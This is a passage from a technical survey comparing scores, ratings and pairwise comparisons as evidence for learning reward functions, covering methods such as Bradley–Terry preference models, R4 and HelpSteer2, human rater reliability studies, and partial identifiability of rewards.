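"Task completion" here is a weighted score, not a success rate. It combines the user's preference for the agreed slot with the system's preference, which counts half as much.

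The best learned policy finished almost two turns sooner than the hand-written one, but the appointments were worth about 10% less. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise because the length of a conversation is known to have a large effect on satisfaction. They may be right if the fitted model trades speed against appointment quality as people would. But in the original conversations, only one slot was ever free for both sides, so the people who gave the ratings never had to choose between a quick appointment and a better one. The model's trade-off is therefore a guess, and the experiment had no real users to judge the result. The gain in predicted rating is also small, at 0.18 points on a ten-point scale.

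More data didn't restore the quality of the appointments. Task completion dropped to 0.796 with 500 scored conversations and was slightly lower with 1,500. This should be expected when all the scores come from the same model, because extra scores help the agent meet that model's criteria more precisely, including where the model is wrong about people.

### Neural rewards and rougher judgments

Later systems replace the linear reward with a neural network, and many collect scores during training, so the judge sees better attempts as the agent improves. They also rely less on the exact values of the scores.

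In the 2023 system from *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, a judge scores trajectories from 0 to 10. The reward network is trained to predict which of two trajectories has the higher score, as if the judge had compared them, rather than being fitted to the scores directly. The training label is more confident when the scores are further apart. With the published settings, a half-point difference gives a label of 92% and a five-point difference gives 99%. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that turning numerical scores into pairs doesn't consistently help.

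Most of the 2023 experiments used a scripted teacher that converted true returns into scores. On four simulated robot tasks, agents trained from these scores took longer to learn than agents trained on the true reward but eventually did as well. The learned reward correlated strongly with the true reward after 250 scores for a running robot and after 500 for a robot arm pressing a button. The researchers also added noise to the scores. When the noisy scores had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the accurate scores, the adjustable labels worked better than treating every pair as certain. At about 0.65, the labels still helped on the button task but not on the running task.

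In another test, one scripted teacher preferred the arm to press the button with the tip of its gripper, and another preferred the side. Each agent learned the style its teacher preferred. A reward just for pressing the button would not have distinguished between the two styles.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask for even less. A rater puts each short clip into a class such as "bad", "fair" or "good". The network's predicted returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the method places boundaries B₀, B₁, … between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there. The probability that a clip with rescaled return R gets rating i is then proportional to

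exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The expression is largest when R lies halfway between the two boundaries of the class, and k sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be. Suppose someone rates the courier's routes A, B and C as good, fair and bad. Under the true weights, the rescaled returns are 1, 0.73 and 0, and the class boundaries are 0.36 and 0.86. With k = 30, the model gives both A and B a 93% chance of the rating they received. Training adjusts the reward to maximize the probabilities of the observed ratings.

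Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out a flaw in this formula. Because the probability peaks in the middle of a class, training pulls all the clips with the same rating towards the same return, even if some of them are much better than others. Their method, R4, instead picks one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If the learned reward puts route B above route A, for instance, both ranks are off by one and the penalty is 2/3. If the order is right, the penalty is zero. (The method uses a smoothed version of ranking, because ordinary ranks change in jumps and give the network no gradient to follow.)

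Kharyal and colleagues prove that when ratings are free of errors, the rewards with zero penalty are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. A reward can do this and still be wrong. The courier's true weights have zero penalty, but so do the weights (2, 1.5, 8.5), which reward walking through mud. Accurate scores for the same three routes ruled those weights out. Ratings are easier to give consistently than exact scores, but they don't show how much better one route is than another.

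In simulated tests, R4 tolerated rating errors much better than White and colleagues' older method. On a double-pendulum balancing task, Kharyal and colleagues moved a proportion of the ratings into a neighbouring class. R4 did about as well with 80% of its ratings moved as the older method did with 10% moved.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) partly returns to fitting numbers. The method turns each rating into a numerical target, penalises the squared distance between that target and the predicted return, and combines this penalty with the older formula, learning how much weight to give each. Despite the title, all of the ratings were synthetic, with 2,000 for each setting on six simulated control tasks. The combination consistently did better than the older formula alone. It also outperformed training on the true reward in every task, but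 only with a suitable number of rating classes, which the researchers chose by comparing the results of five options.

### What happened with human raters

Three of these studies trained neural rewards on human judgments:

| Study | Raters | Task | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boosting Feedback Efficiency* | Two or four (the paper gives both numbers) | Robot arm pressing a button | About 300 scores from 0 to 10 |
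| White and colleagues | 20 | Running, swimming or a backflip | 30 minutes of ratings each, in two classes |
| Kharyal and colleagues | 8 | Arm reaching for a target, one-legged hopping, or both | 100 ratings per task each, in 4 to 12 classes |

All of the tasks were simulated. In the first study, the scores were enough to train a good policy, but the study included so few people that it was more a demonstration of the interface than a test of how people score.

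White and colleagues recruited people with no experience of the tasks and showed them clips of one or two seconds. Ratings worked about as well as pairwise comparisons or better, but results varied a lot between raters. In the running task, the agent trained on one person's ratings finished with a return below −10, while most of the others finished above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants hadn't understood the task, and they also report averages for only the three best raters. Those averages look better, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary rater can achieve because the raters were chosen by their results. The backflip task has no built-in reward, so the researchers judged it from videos of the best policies, which showed that the robot had learned to do a backflip from ratings.

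Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many rating classes to use and add a new one when they saw a clip worse than any before. Some people put only one clip in a class, and clips with similar true returns often received different ratings. R4 still did clearly better than the older method, with an average return of −27.7 against −44.6 on the reaching task (closer to zero is better) and 1,410 against 724 on the hopping task.

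On the reaching task, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. This is the best evidence here that results with simulated judges carry over to people. But the raters had detailed instructions on what to look for. For hopping, the instructions gave an order from worst to best: falling over at once, standing briefly, hopping once, and hopping repeatedly. Seven of the eight raters also had a background in computing or AI. Raters who disagree about what makes a good attempt would be a harder test.

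Clip length also mattered. Kharyal and colleagues found that 50 steps of hopping were too few for a person to judge, but much longer clips make it harder to learn a reward, so they limited clips to 200 steps.

### Ratings from a vision-language model

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. The model received a written description of the task and images of the attempt, analysed what had happened, and then rated it.

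White and colleagues' formula often failed with these ratings, for two reasons. First, nearly every attempt early in training is bad, so a batch of training examples may contain only one class, and the network learns to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues fixed this by including every class in each batch. Second, the model mislabeled some attempts, so they switched to a measure of error that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This change made the largest difference.

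Their method did best on six of seven simulated tests, which covered moving objects with a robot arm and carrying out household instructions. For picking up and putting down objects, it did better than the benchmark's own reward, probably because that reward is given only for success, while the learned one also credits progress. The researchers then tested the method on a real robot arm, using 50 demonstrations per task that the model rated afterwards. The arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when it trained on a reward for success alone and 23% when it copied the demonstrations.

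The best number of rating classes seems to depend on the task and the rater. Gemini's ratings were most useful with two classes for sweeping a puck into a hole, where an attempt either succeeds or doesn't, and with three for opening a drawer, which can be half open. Four classes made results worse on both tasks, though a newer model might handle them better. When one of White and colleagues' researchers rated clips of the running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. R4 is less sensitive to the number of classes in simulation, which makes it easier to let raters choose how many to use.

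## How do pairwise comparisons teach a reward, and when do they beat scores?

A rater comparing two attempts only has to look at both, while scoring attempts one at a time requires holding the same standard from the first to the last. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method on comparisons partly for this reason, and reward learning for language models still follows the same outline.

### From choices to a reward

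The method trains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other, the reward network, takes what the agent observes and does at one moment and outputs a reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts short clips from these attempts and asks a person to compare them in pairs.
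3. The reward network trains on all the choices collected so far.

The three processes run in parallel. As the policy improves, people see better attempts, and the reward network learns about situations that the early policy never reached.

The reward network needs a rule that turns rewards into predictions about choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, without discounting. Then

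P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, just as Elo predicts a chess result from the difference between two players' ratings. Under the courier's true weights, route A's return exceeds route B's by 3, so the model predicts that people prefer A 95.3% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential rule, but its denominator covers every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced. Here the denominator covers only two clips, so there is no hard-to-compute normalising constant. The model assumes that people judge a clip by its summed rewards, but they may instead judge it by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

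Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual choices:

loss = −Σ [y₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + y₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The label (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose clip 1, (0, 1) if they chose clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. The system drops pairs that the person declined to compare. Under the courier's true weights, choosing A over B adds 0.05 to the loss, and choosing B over A adds 3.05.

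If the reward is linear in features, each choice moves the weights by the chosen option's feature sums minus the rejected option's, multiplied by the step size and the probability the model gave the rejected option. Suppose the weights start at zero and a person prefers route A to route B. The model gave each route a 50% chance, so with a step size of 1 the weights move by half of (3, −2, 0), or (1.5, −1, 0). The road weight goes up, the mud weight goes down, and the delivery weight stays the same because both routes deliver the parcel. Later choices of A over B move the weights less, because the model now gives B a lower probability.

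Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. If someone accidentally chose route C over route A, the loss would be 3 instead of 11, so one slip would distort the reward less.

They also trained several reward networks on different samples of the choices and averaged their outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs on which these networks disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

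### What the 2017 experiments achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human choices per task were enough to train agents almost as good as ones trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained agents with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true return. On every task except the four-legged "ant", human choices ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to about equally useful. Human choices worked better for the ant because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot, which was useful guidance early in training.

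With 1,400 simulated choices, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets positive feedback sooner.

Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human choices per game, the agents improved substantially on most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score provides little guidance at first. People favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

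The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. In less than an hour, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 of their own comparisons. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. At US minimum wage, the human labour for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. SBIRL could have the same problem, because a reward fitted to old recordings may be wrong in situations that only a better policy reaches.

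The network learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in that range.

### From clips to answers

The method passed into language-model training with little change. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, cite work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. Instead of watching two clips, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces one number at the end of an answer. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, training maximises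 the logarithm of

P(y⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The whole answer gets a single reward, so the method no longer has to divide credit among steps. As before, only differences between rewards matter, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt would not change any prediction.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparison is still the most common way to train a reward model, partly because comparisons are simple and fit naturally into a probabilistic model of choice. The textbook also warns against treating the choices as ground truth, since two reasonable people may disagree and a rater may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

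### The argument for scores

El Asri and colleagues had argued for scores over comparisons a year before Christiano's paper. They claimed that scoring takes less effort and made two other arguments. The first was that a score contains more information than a comparison, since it implicitly compares a trajectory with all the others. This is right but incomplete, because the implied comparisons depend on one another. If the judge gives one trajectory out of a hundred a badly wrong score, up to 99 of the implied comparisons can be wrong.

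Their other argument was that preference methods learned a policy, whereas SBIRL learned a reward. A reward can transfer to another environment and lets the agent keep improving by reinforcement learning. The argument was already too broad in 2016. Christiano and colleagues describe 2012 work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli that fitted a reward to comparisons, although that reward measured only the distance to an unknown target policy. After 2017 the argument no longer applied, because learning a reward from comparisons had become practical for large problems.

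Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. This was an impression from running the experiments, but they did test how the two kinds of evidence affect training. They replaced the choices with an oracle that reported the exact return of each clip, and fitted the reward to these numbers by least squares. This is close to SBIRL with a neural network and a perfect judge.

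Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks. The researchers attribute this to the rewards varying a lot in size, which makes the numbers hard to fit, whereas predicting a choice is easier. In the Atari games, they avoided this difficulty by reducing each reward to little more than its sign. The two methods gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

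The oracle never made a mistake, so the experiment does not test whether people are better at comparing than at scoring. The difficulty with regression probably would not arise with human scores either, because a judge who marks from 0 to 10 produces numbers in a narrow, known range.

### When the judge's scale shifts

Scores have a more serious weakness, which the courier example brings out. Suppose the judge is perfectly consistent but starts the scale 5 points higher, so that routes A, B and C get 11, 8 and 0 instead of 6, 3 and −5. The equations become

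- Route A: 4r + d = 11
- Route B: r + 2m + d = 8
- Route C: 2r + m = 0

The solution is about (0.43, −0.86, 9.29). Road steps now have a positive reward, so an agent free to wander would gain by walking in circles on the road. The judge ranks the routes correctly and gets every difference between their scores right, but SBIRL assumes that a trajectory with no rewards in it scores zero. The fit therefore spreads the extra 5 points over the weights for road, mud and deliveries.

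The regression can also estimate the shift if we add an unknown constant b to every predicted score. That makes four unknowns, so the learner needs a fourth route. If the judge gives 9 to a delivery route with six road steps (true return 4), the regression recovers the true weights and b = 5. One extra route is enough if a single judge shifts every score by the same amount. With many judges, or one judge whose standards drift, each judge or period needs its own constant.

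Real shifts can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, and each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, a range of about a third of the scale's length. The spread of scores also differed, with one expert giving a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items and another to 81%. Standards can also change within one person, which psychologists call response shift. Kharyal and colleagues' rating method allows for this by sorting poor attempts into fine classes early in training and merging those classes once better attempts appear.

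Taking the difference between two of a judge's scores cancels any constant shift in that judge's scale, so the shift doesn't have to be estimated. Route A beats route B by 3 and route C by 11 whether the scale starts at 0 or at 5. Differences still depend on how widely a judge spreads the scores, because stretching the scale also stretches the gaps. Asking only which route is better avoids both problems, because the judge doesn't use a scale.

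The differences leave out the absolute level of reward. They don't show whether route C is worse than staying at home, and the weights (1, 0, 9) fit them as well as the true weights do. Choices between two clips have the same limitation. As White and colleagues point out, people can't say that one clip is better but both are bad, so the learner has no measure of how far it still is from what people want.

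### Do people compare better than they score?

In principle, scores should never be worse than comparisons, because scores can be turned into a ranking. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this holds for people. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

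| Task | Errors, choosing | Errors, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
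| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choosing led to fewer errors on all seven tasks. Taglines and search results have no right answers, so for those the figures show how often people disagreed. The difference was largest for distances, where the converted scores were hardly better than chance. People apparently don't choose by estimating two numbers and then comparing them. The advantage was only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, the tasks most like judging an agent's behaviour.

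Each choice contains less information than a number, so comparisons can produce worse estimates even when people make fewer errors with them. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise makes up for this. If n scores with noise σ cover d items evenly, the average squared error of the estimated qualities is dσ²/n. For comparisons, the error is also proportional to d/n. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of judgments or items.

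The theorem doesn't locate the crossing point in practice, because its lower and upper limits on the error for comparisons differ by a factor of more than 500 million when the noise is as large as the greatest possible quality. More usefully, the researchers recommend running a small pilot with items whose true values are known and measuring the noise in both kinds of judgment.

They did this for three of the tasks, estimating the true values from the answers of five people at a time. For distances, comparisons halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes, the improvement was smaller. For spelling mistakes, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is far smaller than the variation between groups of five. The researchers stretched both sets of estimates to fit the correct range before measuring the error, which helps the comparisons because they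 contain no information about the range.

Later studies have mostly found that comparisons are more consistent across people than scores. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. The reliability between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. In the aesthetics study, each rater's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. These advantages are moderate, and the ranges in the aesthetics study overlap a good deal.

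People also seem to recognise their own preferences better in rankings built from comparisons. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), participants judged the same items in three ways and then picked the ranking that best matched their views. They clearly favoured the ranking from their pairwise choices, though they also tended to favour whichever method they had used last. Many found an open-ended numerical scale hard to use because they had to remember all the numbers they had already assigned.

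The evidence on speed is less consistent. Comparing was faster in the Mechanical Turk tasks and saved about six seconds per page in the gesture study. But when White and colleagues used clips of simulated robots, participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute and only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding and less frustrating. A likely reason is that each comparison required watching two clips. Participants got through more than 17 clips a minute when comparing, so comparing was faster per clip. Rating was also unusually easy in that study because there were only two classes, good and bad. A rating with two classes provides just one bit of information, so White and colleagues' objection that a comparison provides only one bit applies to their ratings too.

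### How reliable is a single choice?

Comparisons can be unreliable even when they are more consistent than scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between answers from language models that used their memory of the user in different ways. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it isn't clearly different from chance.

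Comparisons produce better results when the task has a definite rule. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged simulated robots using instructions that included a tiebreaker, and 12.8% of their pairwise choices contradicted the true reward. An interface that showed many clips at once reduced this to 10.8%. It also let the experts express 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of random answers that would make only 5% of choices wrong. The remaining errors probably come from close pairs, for which the Bradley–Terry model already predicts fairly frequent mistakes.

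Researchers often deal with unreliable choices by discarding close pairs. The memory study, for example, tested its models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the data cleaner, but it removes the pairs where a comparison could add the most to a rating, since two answers that both deserve a 3 may still differ in quality.

### One set of scores, fitted in two ways

A researcher who already has scores can still train on differences between them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, from September 2026, Junghyun Lee and colleagues analyse when this helps. They assume that a learner has several scored answers to each prompt, and that each score has three parts:

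score = f(x, a) + b(x) + noise

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer, and f is the function to be learned. The offset b(x) can be anything, as long as it is the same for every answer to a prompt. For example, a judge may give low marks to every answer to a very hard question.

The offset has no effect on which answer is best, but it can mislead a learner that fits the scores directly. Suppose the hard prompts are mostly about mathematics. A model that can't represent the difficulty of the prompt may blame the low marks on something in the answers, such as equations, and then prefer answers without them. With two answers to the same prompt, subtraction removes the offset:

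score₁ − score₂ = f(x, a₁) − f(x, a₂) + noise₁ − noise₂

Lee and colleagues call fitting the scores directly *value regression* and fitting their differences *value difference regression*. Both use squared error. Fitting the differences for every pair within a prompt is equivalent to subtracting that prompt's average error from each error before squaring, so it needs no more computation than value regression.

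When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate functions, the error bound for value regression contains a term for the offset that more data doesn't remove, while the bound for value difference regression has no such term. In one constructed problem, value regression chooses the wrong answers with high probability even with many prompts, but value difference regression almost certainly finds the best policy.

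With linear features, neither fitting scores directly nor fitting their differences is always better. Consider a single prompt with two possible answers whose feature values are 1 and 2, and no offset, so the expected scores are θ and 2θ. Direct fitting can estimate θ from any score. Fitting differences can estimate it only from pairs that contain both answers, and if the second answer makes up 1% of the data, only about 2% of pairs do. So subtraction removes a bias but can discard most of the useful data. Subtraction can do better when a rare feature describes only the prompt. Direct fitting has to estimate that feature's weight from few examples, while subtraction cancels the feature, so the learner doesn't need the weight.

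A simulation showed both effects by varying the size of the offset and how often the data contained informative pairs. Without an offset, direct fitting did better in all eight random versions of the problem at every nonzero frequency of informative pairs. When such pairs were rare, a large enough offset reversed the result.

They then tested linear models on answers from a small language model, with 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. Three existing reward models supplied the scores. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, fitting the differences between scores did better than fitting the scores themselves for all three reward models. With 512, fitting differences reduced the loss from choosing a worse answer by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few projects could afford 64 human scores per prompt, so these results apply mainly to automatic judges. The analysis also covers differences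 between numerical scores, and whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry model is unknown.

The offset cancels only if both items share it. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used pairs that may not. A language model read hospital discharge summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery). The researchers turned the scores into pairs of patients and trained a reward with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss:

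log(1 + exp(margin − (R₁ − R₂)))

Patient 1 is the one with the higher score, and the margin grows with the gap between the scores. A patient who recovered well must therefore be rated further above one who died than above one who partly recovered. Plain choices would lose this information about how much better one outcome was than the other. But the two patients may have arrived in very different condition, and comparing them doesn't correct for that. The reward network has to account for the difference using the measurements in each patient's record.

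### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

The most direct test for language models needs both scores and comparisons of the same answers, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For each pair of answers, three to five people usually rated both for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). Filtering left 7,118 pairs. The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should give the better of two answers a higher reward.

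| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength of preference (1 to 3) | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated further | 94.1 |

Ratings did as well as preferences on a test made up entirely of comparisons. With about 3,000 tasks, chance can easily produce a difference of 0.3 points. Preferences scored somewhat lower, at 91.5, when training ignored their strength. They scored 91.5 again when training used the strength to require a wider gap between the two rewards, but multiplying the loss by the strength made up most of the difference. Kharyal and colleagues cite work in robotics where people who could say how strongly they preferred one option provided better training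 data than people who simply chose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it.

The strength of people's preference between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the answers' ratings. Still, when two answers had the same rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why training on both ratings and preferences worked best, though the gain was small. The same people rated each answer just before comparing the two, so their preferences probably reflect their ratings more than if they had only compared the answers.

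On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about preferences was 0.489 in the raw data. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs without a clear winner. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.791, so comparisons had higher agreement only after this filtering.

Training on ratings had a practical advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure: the model's scores could be used with a fixed threshold to discard poor answers from a dataset. The scores were usually between 0 and 4 and kept the meaning of the original ratings, so a 4 meant a perfectly helpful answer. The best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.65, which couldn't be used this way because they were meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

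The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), consists of human preferences across many tasks and languages. But comparisons can also be used without the Bradley–Terry loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether an answer had won or lost its comparison generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two datasets.

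The same paper reports that the reward model learned more from comparing answers to different prompts than from comparing answers to the same prompt. The comparisons were labeled using an existing reward model, which scored every answer on one scale, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good proof, and any difference in their standards for poems and proofs would end up in the reward.

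### Which pairs to compare

The value of a set of comparisons also depends on how the pairs connect. If people compare the courier's successful deliveries only with each other, and failed deliveries only with each other, the delivery feature cancels in every pair, so no number of choices would reveal that deliveries matter. Shah and colleagues analyse a slightly better case, in which a single pair links two large groups of items. Their error bound grows with the cube of the number of items, because the position of one group relative to the other depends on that pair. If people compare every item with every other, the bound grows with the square.

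A much smaller set of pairs can work equally well. Shah and colleagues get the same growth rate when each item is compared with only a few others, provided the pairs link all the items tightly.

For language models, developers often build pairs by generating N answers, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues show that a larger N widens the gap between the two answers, so the reward model learns more from each comparison. But it also makes the preferred answers more alike, so the data contain fewer comparisons in the middle of the range. They recommend a large N when judgments are scarce and a small N when generating answers uses most of the budget.

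The choice of N also affects the size of the learned rewards. In the simplest case analysed, the rejected answer is a fresh random one and the judge never errs. The learned reward then ranks answers correctly, but the gap between the best possible answer and a median one is about 0.69 × (N − 1), which is 0.69 when N is 2 and 4.85 when N is 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first gap implies that people would prefer the best answer 67% of the time and the second implies 99%, even though the judge's opinion of the two answers is the same in both cases.

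## How much of the reward can each kind of evidence reveal?

Several rewards can fit the same evidence perfectly, even when the evidence is unlimited and people produce it exactly as the method assumes. The true reward is then only *partially identifiable*, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, the zero reward makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrations that are assumed to be optimal.

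*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity each common kind of evidence leaves. It treats a source of evidence as a function from a reward to the data people would produce under that reward. If two rewards give the same data, no learner can tell them apart. Training a policy is also a function of the reward, and the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

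### Two changes that leave behaviour the same

*Potential shaping*, which adversarial IRL tries to separate from the reward, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is zero wherever the task ends. Each move from s to s′ then changes the reward by the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the courier walks from home to a bridge for a reward of −1, and from the bridge to the customer for a reward of 9. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Now suppose the bridge has a potential of 4 and everywhere else has a potential of zero. The first move earns −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, the second earns 9 − 4 = 5, and the return is still 2.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.1. Walking back and forth over the bridge gains nothing, because each departure cancels the bonus for arriving. In general, shaping lowers the return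 of every trajectory by the potential of its starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that don't have this form. They also proved that, when nothing is known about the environment, shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes certain to preserve optimal policies.

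The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. For example, suppose a ferry is on time half the time, and a courier's reward is 6 when it is on time and −2 when it is late, for an average of 2. Rewards of −10 for an on-time ferry and 14 for a late one also average 2, so a courier who preferred late ferries in this way would take the ferry exactly as often. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions in any way.

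### What each source leaves undetermined

The table gives the main theorems of Skalse and colleagues for a fixed environment and unlimited data. A whole trajectory runs from a starting state to the end of the task, or forever if the task has no end, whereas a clip can start anywhere and have any length. The Boltzmann rows assume the learner knows how noisy people's choices are.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
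|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips | None, except for impossible transitions | Yes |
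| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the shaping in the fourth row, and multiplication by a positive number | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments much more | Not always |

Evidence from whole trajectories also can't reveal the reward for transitions that no trajectory reaches.

The first row describes a very large set of rewards. One can assign any value Ψ(s) to each state, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so actions never taken must be worse. This excludes the zero reward. If the learner has data only from the states the demonstrator visits, the rewards in unvisited states can be almost anything that doesn't make those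 states worth visiting.

Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals more because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives in the same state, though not how good the state itself is. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the frequencies stay the same. Maximum-causal-entropy behaviour leaves the same ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues in 2021. In that version, the reward doesn't depend on the next state, so redistribution is impossible and shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

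The third row applies to score-based IRL with a perfect judge. This is why El Asri and colleagues couldn't divide the reward between two transitions in their telephone system, since moving reward from one to the other is potential shaping. Linear features can remove the ambiguity by making shaping impossible to express. In the courier example, three accurate scores determined all three weights.

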